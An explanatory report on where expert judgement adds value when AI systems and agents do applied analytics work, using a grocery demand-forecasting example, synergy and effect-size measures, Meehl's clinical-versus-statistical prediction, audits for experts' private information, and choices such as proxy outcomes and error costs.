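# Human oversight of AI in applied analytics: where expert judgement is needed and how to measure what it adds

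## What experts do when AI does the analysis

Applied analytics is the use of data and models to inform decisions, from framing the question to acting on the result. For example, a bank scores loan applicants, a hospital ranks patients by risk, and a shop works out how much milk to order. For decades, analysts did most of this work themselves using statistical software. AI systems now do a large part of it. Some are predictive models, which turn past data into a number. Others are AI agents, which plan, run code and revise their own work over many steps without a person directing each one. Most agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

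This leaves organisations asking which decisions should stay with experts and, when an expert and an AI system work together, how much of the result is due to the expert. Both questions concern expert judgement, which is the assessment a trained person makes without simply taking it from a model's output, and human oversight, which is a person's power and practical ability to check, correct, overrule or stop an AI system's work. The answers can differ even within a single analysis, because it involves a series of quite different tasks.

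### A weekly demand forecast

Timpone and Yang (2025), in *AI, Humans, and Data Science*, divide a data project into planning, execution and activation (turning results into action). They propose that people lead the planning and activation, and that AI lead the execution. They argue this from the nature of the tasks rather than from a test, but a retailer's forecast shows why the division is plausible and where it becomes less clear. Suppose a grocery chain has 200 stores and 5,000 products, and must decide every week how many units of each product to send to each store.

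Someone first has to choose the question, the outcome to predict and the data. A retailer may want to forecast demand, but its tills record only sales. If the yoghurt ran out on Thursday, the records show no sales on Friday, and a model that treats sales as demand will underestimate how much yoghurt customers want on Fridays. Someone also has to decide whether the week of a snowstorm is an error to delete or a real extreme to keep. An AI agent can propose definitions, write the cleaning code and list the suspicious weeks. Taback (2026), in *Generative AI Spotlights the Human Core of Data Science*, argues that it cannot originate the judgements themselves, which depend on knowing why the data exist and what process produced them, though he calls his account a snapshot of present systems. A person can contribute private information, which is relevant to the forecast but absent from the model's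 data. For example, a store manager may remember that the shelf was empty.

AI does most in building and checking the model. From a request in plain English, an agent can fit several models, tune them, compare them and draft the write-up. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, one agent combines sales records, loyalty-card histories, holidays and promotions into a forecast for every product in every outlet, and passes it directly to other agents that handle stock monitoring and ordering. Taback observes that different AI systems tend to produce similar code and similar strategies for the same task, so human judgement matters most where the conventional approach fails. For example, a standard check of a forecasting model hides some of the data and tests the model's predictions against it. If the hidden weeks are chosen at random, the model can use the weeks on either side,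 so it will look more accurate than it will be when predicting next week from the past alone. The test should hide the latest weeks instead. An agent may well do this, but someone has to know to check which weeks it hid.

The next step is interpretation, such as deciding whether a forecast of 100 tubs of yoghurt for one store, up from 80 last month, reflects a trend or the tail of a promotion. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent for this step. It adjusts a baseline forecast for context, but only through a restricted set of edits, each with its evidence attached, so that a person can audit them. The paper offers a system design and, by its own account, little large-scale testing.

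A forecast is still not an order. Too many tubs tie up money and space, too few lose sales, and the right quantity depends on what each mistake costs. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, express the trade-off as the critical fractile:

ρ = p / (p + h)

Here p is the profit on a unit sold and h is the cost of holding an unsold unit for one period. In the simplest case, with no delivery delay, the retailer should stock up to the level that demand will stay below with probability ρ. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tubs and a standard deviation of 20. If p is 3 and h is 1, ρ is 0.75 and the stock target is about 113 tubs. If p rises to 9, ρ becomes 0.90 and the target rises to about 126 tubs, even though the forecast is the same.

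Software does this arithmetic easily. On a benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems, Baek and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash a formula's recommendation and let the model depart from it. The combination scored 0.538 on a normalised profit scale, against 0.445 for the formula alone and 0.494 for the model alone. Choosing p, however, takes judgement. If a customer who finds no baby milk does the whole weekly shop elsewhere, the margin on one tin badly understates the cost of the empty shelf. How much weight to give that loss depends partly on what sort of shop the chain wants to run.

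Once an order is placed, a person or an AI system has to watch for changes, such as a competitor opening across the road or a delivery failing to arrive. The language models in the same benchmark were good at detecting sudden shifts in demand and lost orders, though they sometimes mistook noise for a shift.

### Doing, directing and reviewing

At each of these stages, a person can do the work, direct it or review it. A person doing the work may use AI as a tool. A person directing it sets the goal and limits while an agent carries out the steps, and a reviewer checks what the agent has produced. The same planner may do all three in one morning.

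| Stage | Doing | Directing | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, outcome and data | Define demand and pick the records | Tell the agent to correct for empty shelves | Compare some corrections with stock records |
| Model | Write and fit the forecast | Require a test on the latest eight weeks | Read the code and rerun the test |
| Interpretation | Explain the rise in yoghurt | Ask for forecasts with and without the promotion | Compare the explanation with store reports |
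| Order | Enter the quantity | Set p, h and a spending limit | Approve, change or reject the proposal |
| Change | Track the errors by hand | Choose which errors raise an alarm | Investigate alarms and stop the system if need be |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions, defining five levels of autonomy by the human's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while a *collaborator* shares the planning and execution with it. A *consultant* supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* gives permission only in specified situations, and an *observer* monitors. The paper's main point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The retailer can buy the most capable agent available and still require it to ask before every order. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework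 (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

In one large set of usage data, people already mostly direct the AI and leave the execution to it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the period. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model to do the classifying. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) describes a case outside software, in which a physicist sets the goals and makes the decisions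 about physics, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex carries out the steps, and the physicist reviews the output and sends it back with comments.

Reviewing an AI's analysis is often demanding. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists who study cells in tissue images use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own data. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, and eight had difficulty following what it was doing while it ran. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures, none of them interactive, and four scientists left it to examine the data in a separate image viewer. One got a usable view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Even with a picture, the scientists needed their knowledge of the tissue to tell whether the result made sense. The sample is small, but a planner who receives a finished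 forecast without the stock records behind it is in much the same position.

The grocery chain has a million forecasts a week. Reviewing every one for ten seconds would take nearly 2,800 hours, the full working week of about 70 people. The chain could instead review only flagged cases, say the 1% of forecasts that depart furthest from last year's sales, which would take one person about 28 hours. But reviewers would then miss any forecast that is wrong but close to last year's sales. Monitoring of the whole system tracks total forecast error by week, region and product group. This can show that the model has got worse since the competitor opened, but a single error, such as 900 tubs of yoghurt about to be sent to one store, will almost never be visible in the totals.

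People seem to move from case-by-case review towards monitoring as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of vigilance. That is a reasonable interpretation of the interruptions, but the figures come mostly from software work and do not measure how many errors went unnoticed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer without enough checking, could exist alongside both trends.

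### Person alone, AI alone, both together

To find out what any of this achieves, one needs three scores on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Let the score be the percentage of forecasts that land within 10% of actual demand, and suppose the retailer runs a trial with these invented results:

| Who makes the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Planners alone | 60 |
| AI alone | 75 |
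| Planners with AI | 70 |

*Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Here the planners gained 10 points from using the AI. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either one alone. The planners and the AI scored 70 together, 5 points below the AI's 75 alone, so there was no synergy. The *added value of the expert* is the joint score minus the score of the AI alone, which here is 70 − 75 = −5. The planners did better with the AI because they accepted many forecasts that beat their own, but they fell short of the AI's score because they made some of its other forecasts worse.

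Researchers who want to compare such results across tasks convert them into an effect size, usually Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two group means by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups) and applies a small correction, because small samples exaggerate the raw ratio:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)]

M₁ and M₂ are the means, s is the pooled standard deviation and N is the total number in both groups. With 20 planners in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the correction is 0.98 and augmentation comes to *g* = 0.98. If the AI's scores on 20 comparable sets of products have the same standard deviation, the comparison with AI alone gives *g* = −0.49. For measures where lower is better, such as error or time, researchers flip the sign. If the planners' scores had varied twice as much, the same 10-point gain would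 have produced half the *g*, though the shop would have gained just as many good forecasts.

Experiments show both patterns. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. At classifying pictures of birds, the scores were 81%, 73% and 90%, which is synergy. The bird task also shows why the expert's added value needs its own name. People added 17 points to the AI's score, but the pair scored only 9 points higher than people alone. Had the pair scored 78%, people would still have added 5 points to the AI's score, but they would have been more accurate working without it.

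Many studies cannot support this kind of subtraction because they never tested the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's results.

### Better results and rightful authority

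A retailer might keep a planner in the process because the orders come out better. That claim can be tested with the three scores, and in the invented trial it is false. The result may also change soon, because AI capability changed fast in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. If next year's model scores 82 alone and the planners with it still reach only 70, their added value will have fallen from −5 to −12 even though they are no worse at their jobs. Every result about what AI can or cannot do therefore needs a date and the model's name.

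Or the retailer might keep the planner because the planner is responsible for the decision. The order commits the company's money, someone must answer for it, and in a shortage someone must decide which neighbourhoods get the baby milk. This reason would still hold if the model became more accurate. The two reasons are easy to confuse. Taback's list of lasting human competences, for instance, includes both causal reasoning and accountability. A better model might one day take over the causal reasoning, but scoring well on a test would not make it accountable.

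The reason for involving a person also determines which comparison matters. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The question is then how to arrange the person's part. Baek and colleagues tested this with 69 participants in a classroom, who played an ordering game on real demand data. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning before entering the final order themselves averaged 0.534 on the profit scale. When the AI placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464. The AI alone scored 0.482, so people improved on its score only when they entered the final orders. The experiment has no true score for people alone, because participants without the AI, who averaged 0.466, still saw a formula's recommendation before ordering.

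## When an expert can improve on a model's prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, a trained person weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases weighs them. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, and the results strongly favoured the formula. In a study of psychiatric patients' response to shock therapy, the formula was much more accurate, even though some of its inputs were vague impressions of the kind that staff formed in their ordinary work. The staff had noticed useful things about their patients, but the formula was better at combining them into a prediction.

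Many clinicians disliked this conclusion. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl defended using group frequencies for single cases. A clinic has to decide about many such people, and it will make fewer mistakes by following the frequencies unless it knows something that sets a person apart. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with answering many such objections, and his reading of the evidence has held up. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a later meta-analysis (a pooling of separate studies) in which the clinician beat the formula in no more than 5% of 136 comparisons.

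These studies compared a person with a formula, so they don't show what happens when the person has both the formula's answer and extra information. Meehl's famous example is the broken leg. A formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data, so the formula doesn't account for them, and a sensible person would ignore the 90%. In the grocery chain, the equivalent might be a store manager who knows that a burst pipe will close the shop on Thursday.

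Experts can also believe they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model lacks, when they haven't. A planner who feels that one store's customers are "different" may overrule the forecast, but that feeling may not improve the prediction. Measuring the value of an expert's knowledge requires a definition that separates the knowledge from how the expert uses it.

### The value of knowing something else

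Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, supply most of what is needed. They call anything informative about the outcome a signal. The AI's output is one signal, A, and what the human knows is another, H. Let Y be the outcome and L(Y, d) the loss from taking decision d when the outcome is Y. The value of a signal S is then

v(S) = L₀ − min E[L(Y, δ(S))]

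L₀ is the expected loss from the best single decision that someone with no signal could make every time. The other term is the expected loss under the best possible rule δ for turning the signal into a decision. So v(S) is the most that the signal could reduce the loss if someone used it perfectly. Amin and colleagues use this to define what an AI adds to a human, v(H, A) − v(H). Exchanging the roles gives the added value of the expert:

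v(H, A) − v(A)

The marginal value of an expert's information can never be negative, because someone who has both that information and the model's prediction can ignore the information. Experts can still make forecasts worse, as the planners did in the invented trial, where their added value was −5 points. Amin and colleagues prove, for squared error and some other common losses, that the gain a person gets from a second signal equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. Their proof concerns a human receiving AI advice, but the same subtraction applies when an expert adds information to a model's prediction. The planners may have known things worth 3 points and then lost 8 by changing forecasts they should have left alone.

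An expert's accuracy alone does not determine how much they can add to a model's prediction. Suppose a planner works from the same sales history as the model and gets 85% of weeks right, while a store manager gets only 65% right but hears about problems the history doesn't show, such as burst pipes. If the model already extracts everything useful from the sales history, the manager can improve on its predictions and the planner can't. High accuracy guarantees that an expert adds value only when it exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the AI's output alone, because someone with access to both could then do better by following the expert.

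Two signals can even be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease. The AI flags 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so someone it flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The same is true of the doctor. If treatment is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%, neither signal would lead to treatment on its own, so each is worth nothing alone. But the doctor and the AI both flag 49 of the people with the disease and about 10 healthy people, so someone flagged by both has an 83% chance of having it.

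An expert can make a forecast worse when she and the AI draw on the same evidence. Suppose a planner sees a promotion coming and raises her forecast. The AI has the promotion calendar and has raised its forecast too. If she treats its high number as independent confirmation and raises hers again, she counts the promotion twice. Amin and colleagues call this habit correlation neglect, and they measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. In their model, a person with this habit still benefits from AI advice when overlap is low. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. At high overlap, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes the best decisions at every level of overlap. That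 last result assumes the habit never changes, so it would not apply to a planner who learns what information the AI already has.

An organisation can use its records to estimate how much human judgement adds to an AI's predictions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits two statistical models of the outcome, one using only the AI's predictions and the other also using the human's decisions. The method then uses each model to choose the decision with the best expected payoff in each case. The estimate is the average difference in actual payoff between the two sets of decisions. It needs checking on cases that were not used to fit the models, because the second model may otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

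Whether an expert's knowledge improves a decision depends heavily on the payoffs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is a loss of 50, so taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third. An expert who can correctly raise the AI's forecast from 50% to 90% is better informed but doesn't change the decision, because both forecasts favor taking the umbrella. An expert who can correctly lower it from 40% to 20% reduces the average loss by 20, because leaving the umbrella behind becomes the better choice. The method also measures only knowledge that affects the expert's recorded decisions, so a manager who knows about the burst pipe but doesn't adjust the forecast will appear to add nothing.

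### Who wins the disagreements

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and an expert in 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. The expert alone is right in 8%, and the AI alone in 18%. If they keep any answer on which they agree, the expert can affect only the 26% of cases where they disagree. Let p be the share of the 8% in which the expert's correct answer prevails, and q the share of the 18% in which the expert's wrong answer prevails. Compared with the AI alone, accuracy changes by

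8p − 18q percentage points

The expert therefore improves on the AI only if p is more than 2.25 times q. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, accuracy rises by 4.8 − 1.8 = 3 percentage points, from 90% to 93%. An expert who always insists (p = q = 1) would lower it to 80%, and one who prevails in a random half of each group (p = q = 0.5) would lower it to 85%. Perfect judgement about when to insist would raise it to 98%.

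These figures change if the errors are not independent. If the expert makes every mistake that the AI makes, plus some others, the 8% falls to zero and no override can help. If the expert is right on every case that the AI gets wrong, the two groups become 10% and 20%, and perfect judgement would get everything right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, generalise this arithmetic. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight "reliance patterns". The last column shows how often each pattern occurs in the example with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

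| Expert's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Pattern | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental overriding | 1.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct adherence | 16.2% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental adherence | 3.2% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Corrective overriding | 4.8% |
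| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0% |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 72% |

Their condition of *Human Correction* holds when corrective overriding is more common than detrimental overriding. Here the rates are 4.8% and 1.8%, and the condition requires 8p to exceed 18q. *Algorithmic Correction* holds when correct adherence is more common than detrimental adherence, here 16.2% against 3.2%. If the final answer is always the shared one when the expert and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the expert, Human Correction is enough, because the AI is right in more of their disagreements and Algorithmic Correction then follows.

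People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI shared. When they do, the margin in each condition (3 points and 13 points in the example) must be larger than the net damage, which is the shared right answers they abandoned minus the shared wrong answers they corrected. An organisation can calculate all this from its own records, as long as it asks for the expert's answer before showing the AI's.

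Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. Synergy appeared only in the three studies where doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, Human Correction failed, and the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes the human intervention that might have corrected its errors. Such a trap would help explain why experiments on average find no synergy.

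Their published counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies without synergy, doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 85% to 91% of cases when the AI was wrong. In two of the three studies with synergy, they did so less often, in 78% and 64% of cases. The doctors in the four studies lost accuracy because they also kept their wrong answers in 59% to 84% of cases when the AI was right. In a study of knee scans, for example, doctors' overrides corrected the AI in 202 cases but replaced its right answer with a wrong one in 238. The doctors seem to have been too stubborn rather than too deferential. Stubbornness does more harm when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override.

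The two explanations call for different remedies. Campagner and colleagues' suggestions for keeping people from deferring to the AI include making them commit to a judgement before they see its advice. All seven studies already did this, which may have encouraged the doctors to stick to their first judgement. The studies were not designed to test either explanation, so the counts cannot show which is right.

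### Why no fixed rule is safe

A fixed rule for combining the two forecasts, such as taking their average, cannot safely replace these judgements. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, for yes-or-no outcomes and two or more *calibrated* forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which they give a 70% chance turn out to be yes. The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes the forecasters' probabilities and returns yes or no. If the rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every possible setting, it must always follow one particular forecaster when all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, rounding that forecaster's probability to yes or no. (If that forecaster gives exactly 50%, the rule may answer either way but must always answer the same way.)

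The standard of reliability is very low, so the result may seem surprising. An example shows how a sensible rule can fall short of it. A planner and a model each forecast whether 100 products will sell out this week:

| Number of products | Planner's forecast | Model's forecast | Number that sell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 50 |
| 25 | 80% | 40% | 10 |
| 25 | 40% | 80% | 10 |

The planner and the model are both calibrated. The planner gives 80% to 75 products, of which 60 sell out, and 40% to 25 products, of which 10 do. The model has the same record, but the two disagree about 50 products. Each alone is right about 75 of the 100 products. Averaging their forecasts gives 60% for the disputed products, so it predicts that all 100 will sell out and is right about only 70. Following whichever forecast is further from 50% gives the same result. The planner's 80% is correct on average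 across all the products that receive it, but much too high for those to which the model gives 40%.

Peng and colleagues identify three situations in which combining forecasts can work. The first is when a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That forecaster is always right, so it is safe to follow them whatever anyone else predicts. This supports letting the model decide and having the expert step in only for obvious errors, such as a forecast for a shop that will be shut. Being 95% sure is not enough, because an expert who is right 95% of the time in general may be right less often when the model disagrees. The second is when forecasters make independent errors, which is why a majority vote of jurors can be more accurate than a single juror. However, nobody can guarantee that a planner's errors will be independent of those of a model trained on the planner's own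 company records. The third is when past records show how outcomes relate to the combination of both forecasts. A retailer with such records would notice that only 40% of disputed products sell out, predict that none of them will, and be right about 80 products out of 100 overall.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Every rule that really combines forecasts does worse than every individual forecaster in some setting, but such settings may be uncommon, and averaging often works well. The theorem also covers only rules that use the probabilities alone, so it does not apply to a planner who reads the reason for a forecast or telephones the store.

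### A test for private information

Records of this kind can also show whether an expert knows anything relevant that is missing from the model's data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for it. They start from the null hypothesis that, among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. If that were true, the expert might still be skilled at reading the features, but anything else in the predictions would be noise. The test works like this:

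1. Pair up past cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction the expert made for the other.
3. Count the expert's errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 1,000.
5. Find how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, reject the null hypothesis.

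Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment, swapping the decisions would make both wrong. In such pairs, a doctor who was only guessing would admit the wrong patient as often as the right one.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from 0 to 23 based on nine features, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home. At least one of these happened to about 42% of patients.

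The doctors were less accurate than a simple cut-off on the score. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors were being careful. They admitted 86% of patients and missed about 1% of those who needed admission, whereas the cut-off of 7 would have missed 27%.

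The doctors also knew something that the score did not include. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, exchanging the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. When the decisions were exchanged at random within pairs, none of 1,000 such shuffles did as well as the real decisions. Each of the 42 exchanges would have produced one missed case and one needless admission, so the result does not depend on which mistake is worse. The evidence that the doctors had private information is strong, but their decisions show only a small amount of it. Random exchanges would have added about 40 errors on average among the 2,000 patients, raising the error rate by 2 percentage points.

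The 42 pairs may also have arisen because being in hospital itself makes a patient more likely to get a procedure, which would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues point out that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure and that they could see whether patients sent home came back. These facts reduce the problem but don't remove it, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

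The test also needs enough near-identical pairs, because with too few it may miss real expertise. Such pairs are easy to find when patients are described by nine coarse features, but harder to find among X-rays, since no two are identical. With only 100 pairs of bleeding patients, the result for the same doctors fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

### Using the expert only where it helps

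*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) relaxes the requirement that cases be nearly identical. It requires only that a group of cases be *algorithmically indistinguishable*, meaning that no model in a chosen class can do much to tell their outcomes apart. Formally, for every model f in the class, the covariance between its prediction and the outcome within the group is at most a small number α. The analyst chooses the class, which might be all the short decision trees that a hospital is willing to use, or the eight products that it could buy.

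The method divides all cases into such groups and uses past data to fit a line in each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion. If the opinion is unrelated to the outcome in a group, the slope is zero and the opinion has no effect on the prediction. Alur and colleagues prove that, in the other groups, the method's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4C² − 2α, where C is the covariance between the expert's opinion and the outcome. For example, suppose half the outcomes in a group are yes and no model can predict which. The best forecast a model can make is 50% for every case, with a squared error of 0.25. If an expert says yes half the time and is right in 70% of cases, C is 0.1, and using the expert's opinion reduces the error to 0.21.

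They tested the approach on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. Both had to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, so their predictions did not distinguish between these patients. Among the patients in this group who had no collapse, the three radiologists correctly identified 43%, 48% and 19%. A hospital could identify the group in advance from the algorithms' predictions alone.

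The size of the benefit depends on how one measures it. The algorithms gave every patient the same answer, which scores zero on the correlation measure that Alur and colleagues used. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse, so the algorithms were still right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were each right only 107 times and the third 97 times, because they missed some real cases. Replacing the algorithms' answers with the radiologists' would therefore have gained almost nothing. The radiologists' opinions were still informative when combined with the group's base rate. When the radiologist who cleared 43% of the healthy patients saw a collapse, the chance of one was 79%, and when that radiologist saw none, it was 49%, a difference that could decide who gets a second scan.

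These radiologists had no private information, because they looked at the same images as the algorithms. They read some of the images differently, and a better algorithm might learn to do the same. Alur and colleagues considered this possibility in another task, where people guessed from photographs whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. A model built to extract what shallow decision trees could learn from 33 recorded features of each photograph was right 72% of the time, while the best-performing set of people was right 67% of the time. The people's guesses still carried information that no shallow tree could extract from those features. A model that worked directly from the photographs might have found it.

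An expert's private information can also be recorded and given to the model. A result like the one from the emergency departments shows that no algorithm using only those nine features can match what the doctors know. It does not show that the doctors' judgement is irreplaceable, because the hospital could add a tenth feature. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them. A doctor can ask whether the patient takes any. If the hospital recorded the answer and gave it to a new model, that part of the doctor's advantage would disappear the next time someone ran the test, although someone would still have to ask the patient.

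## Choices that data cannot settle, and who should make them

Alur and colleagues had to define which patients needed admission before they could score the emergency doctors' decisions. Another researcher might have chosen a broader definition that included patients too frail to cope alone, which would have changed the doctors' score. Collecting more patient records could not have settled the choice, because the two definitions measure different things.

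Throughout their work, analysts have to choose what to predict, which causal assumptions to accept, how to weigh one kind of error against another, and whether to act on the result. A model's accuracy on past data does not settle any of these choices.

### What to predict

A model learns to predict whatever outcome its builders choose. The outcome they care about is often missing from the records, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted what each patient would cost.

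Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score above which the programme automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed this disparity.

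Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted cost, and 27% under the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Choosing between them requires deciding what the programme is for. A hospital that mainly wanted to avoid expensive emergencies might have deliberately chosen to predict cost.

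Even a question that sounds factual can require a choice that data cannot settle. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for one American share fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both results could be correct because the fund's price had risen.

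### Which causal assumptions to accept

Suppose the grocery chain has only ever discounted yoghurt in hot weeks. Each store sells 120 tubs in those weeks and 80 in the others. In one model the discount causes the extra 40 tubs, and in another the heat does. Both fit the past perfectly, and both will keep predicting well as long as the chain keeps to this pattern. But if a manager proposes a discount in a cold week, one model predicts sales of 120 tubs and the other 80. The records contain no such week, so the models' past accuracy cannot show which prediction is right.

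The chain could settle the question with new data by discounting yoghurt in a random selection of stores in cold weeks. Often such an experiment would be unethical, too slow or impossible, and an analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the data arose.

AI can already do some of this reasoning. Gao and Xiao also had AI agents examine ten published papers. In one case, an agent rejected the paper's sample because the researchers had selected it using a variable that the event under study might have changed, which is a well-known source of bias. Gao and Xiao warn that their agents can be wrong, but this is the kind of objection a good human referee would raise.

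### How to weigh the errors

A bank that scores loan applicants can make two mistakes. It can lend to someone who defaults, or refuse someone who would have repaid. Suppose it earns £1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses £5,000 on a default. If *d* is the probability of default, lending pays when

(1 − d) × 1,000 > d × 5,000

This means lending to anyone whose risk is below 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. In general the cut-off is G / (G + L), where G is the gain from a good loan and L the loss from a bad one. The formula for the retailer's stock target has the same form.

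Now suppose the lender is a credit union, owned by its customers, which also counts what a refusal costs a good applicant. If that applicant would pay £1,500 more for a loan elsewhere, G becomes £2,500 and the cut-off rises to 33.3%. The table applies both cut-offs to 1,000 applicants. An accurate model puts 600 of them at a 5% risk of default, 300 at 25% and 100 at 60%.

| | Cut-off 16.7% | Cut-off 33.3% |
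|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 900 |
| Defaults | 30 | 105 |
| Good applicants refused | 265 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Lender's profit | £420,000 | £270,000 |
| Profit minus cost to refused good applicants | £22,500 | £210,000 |

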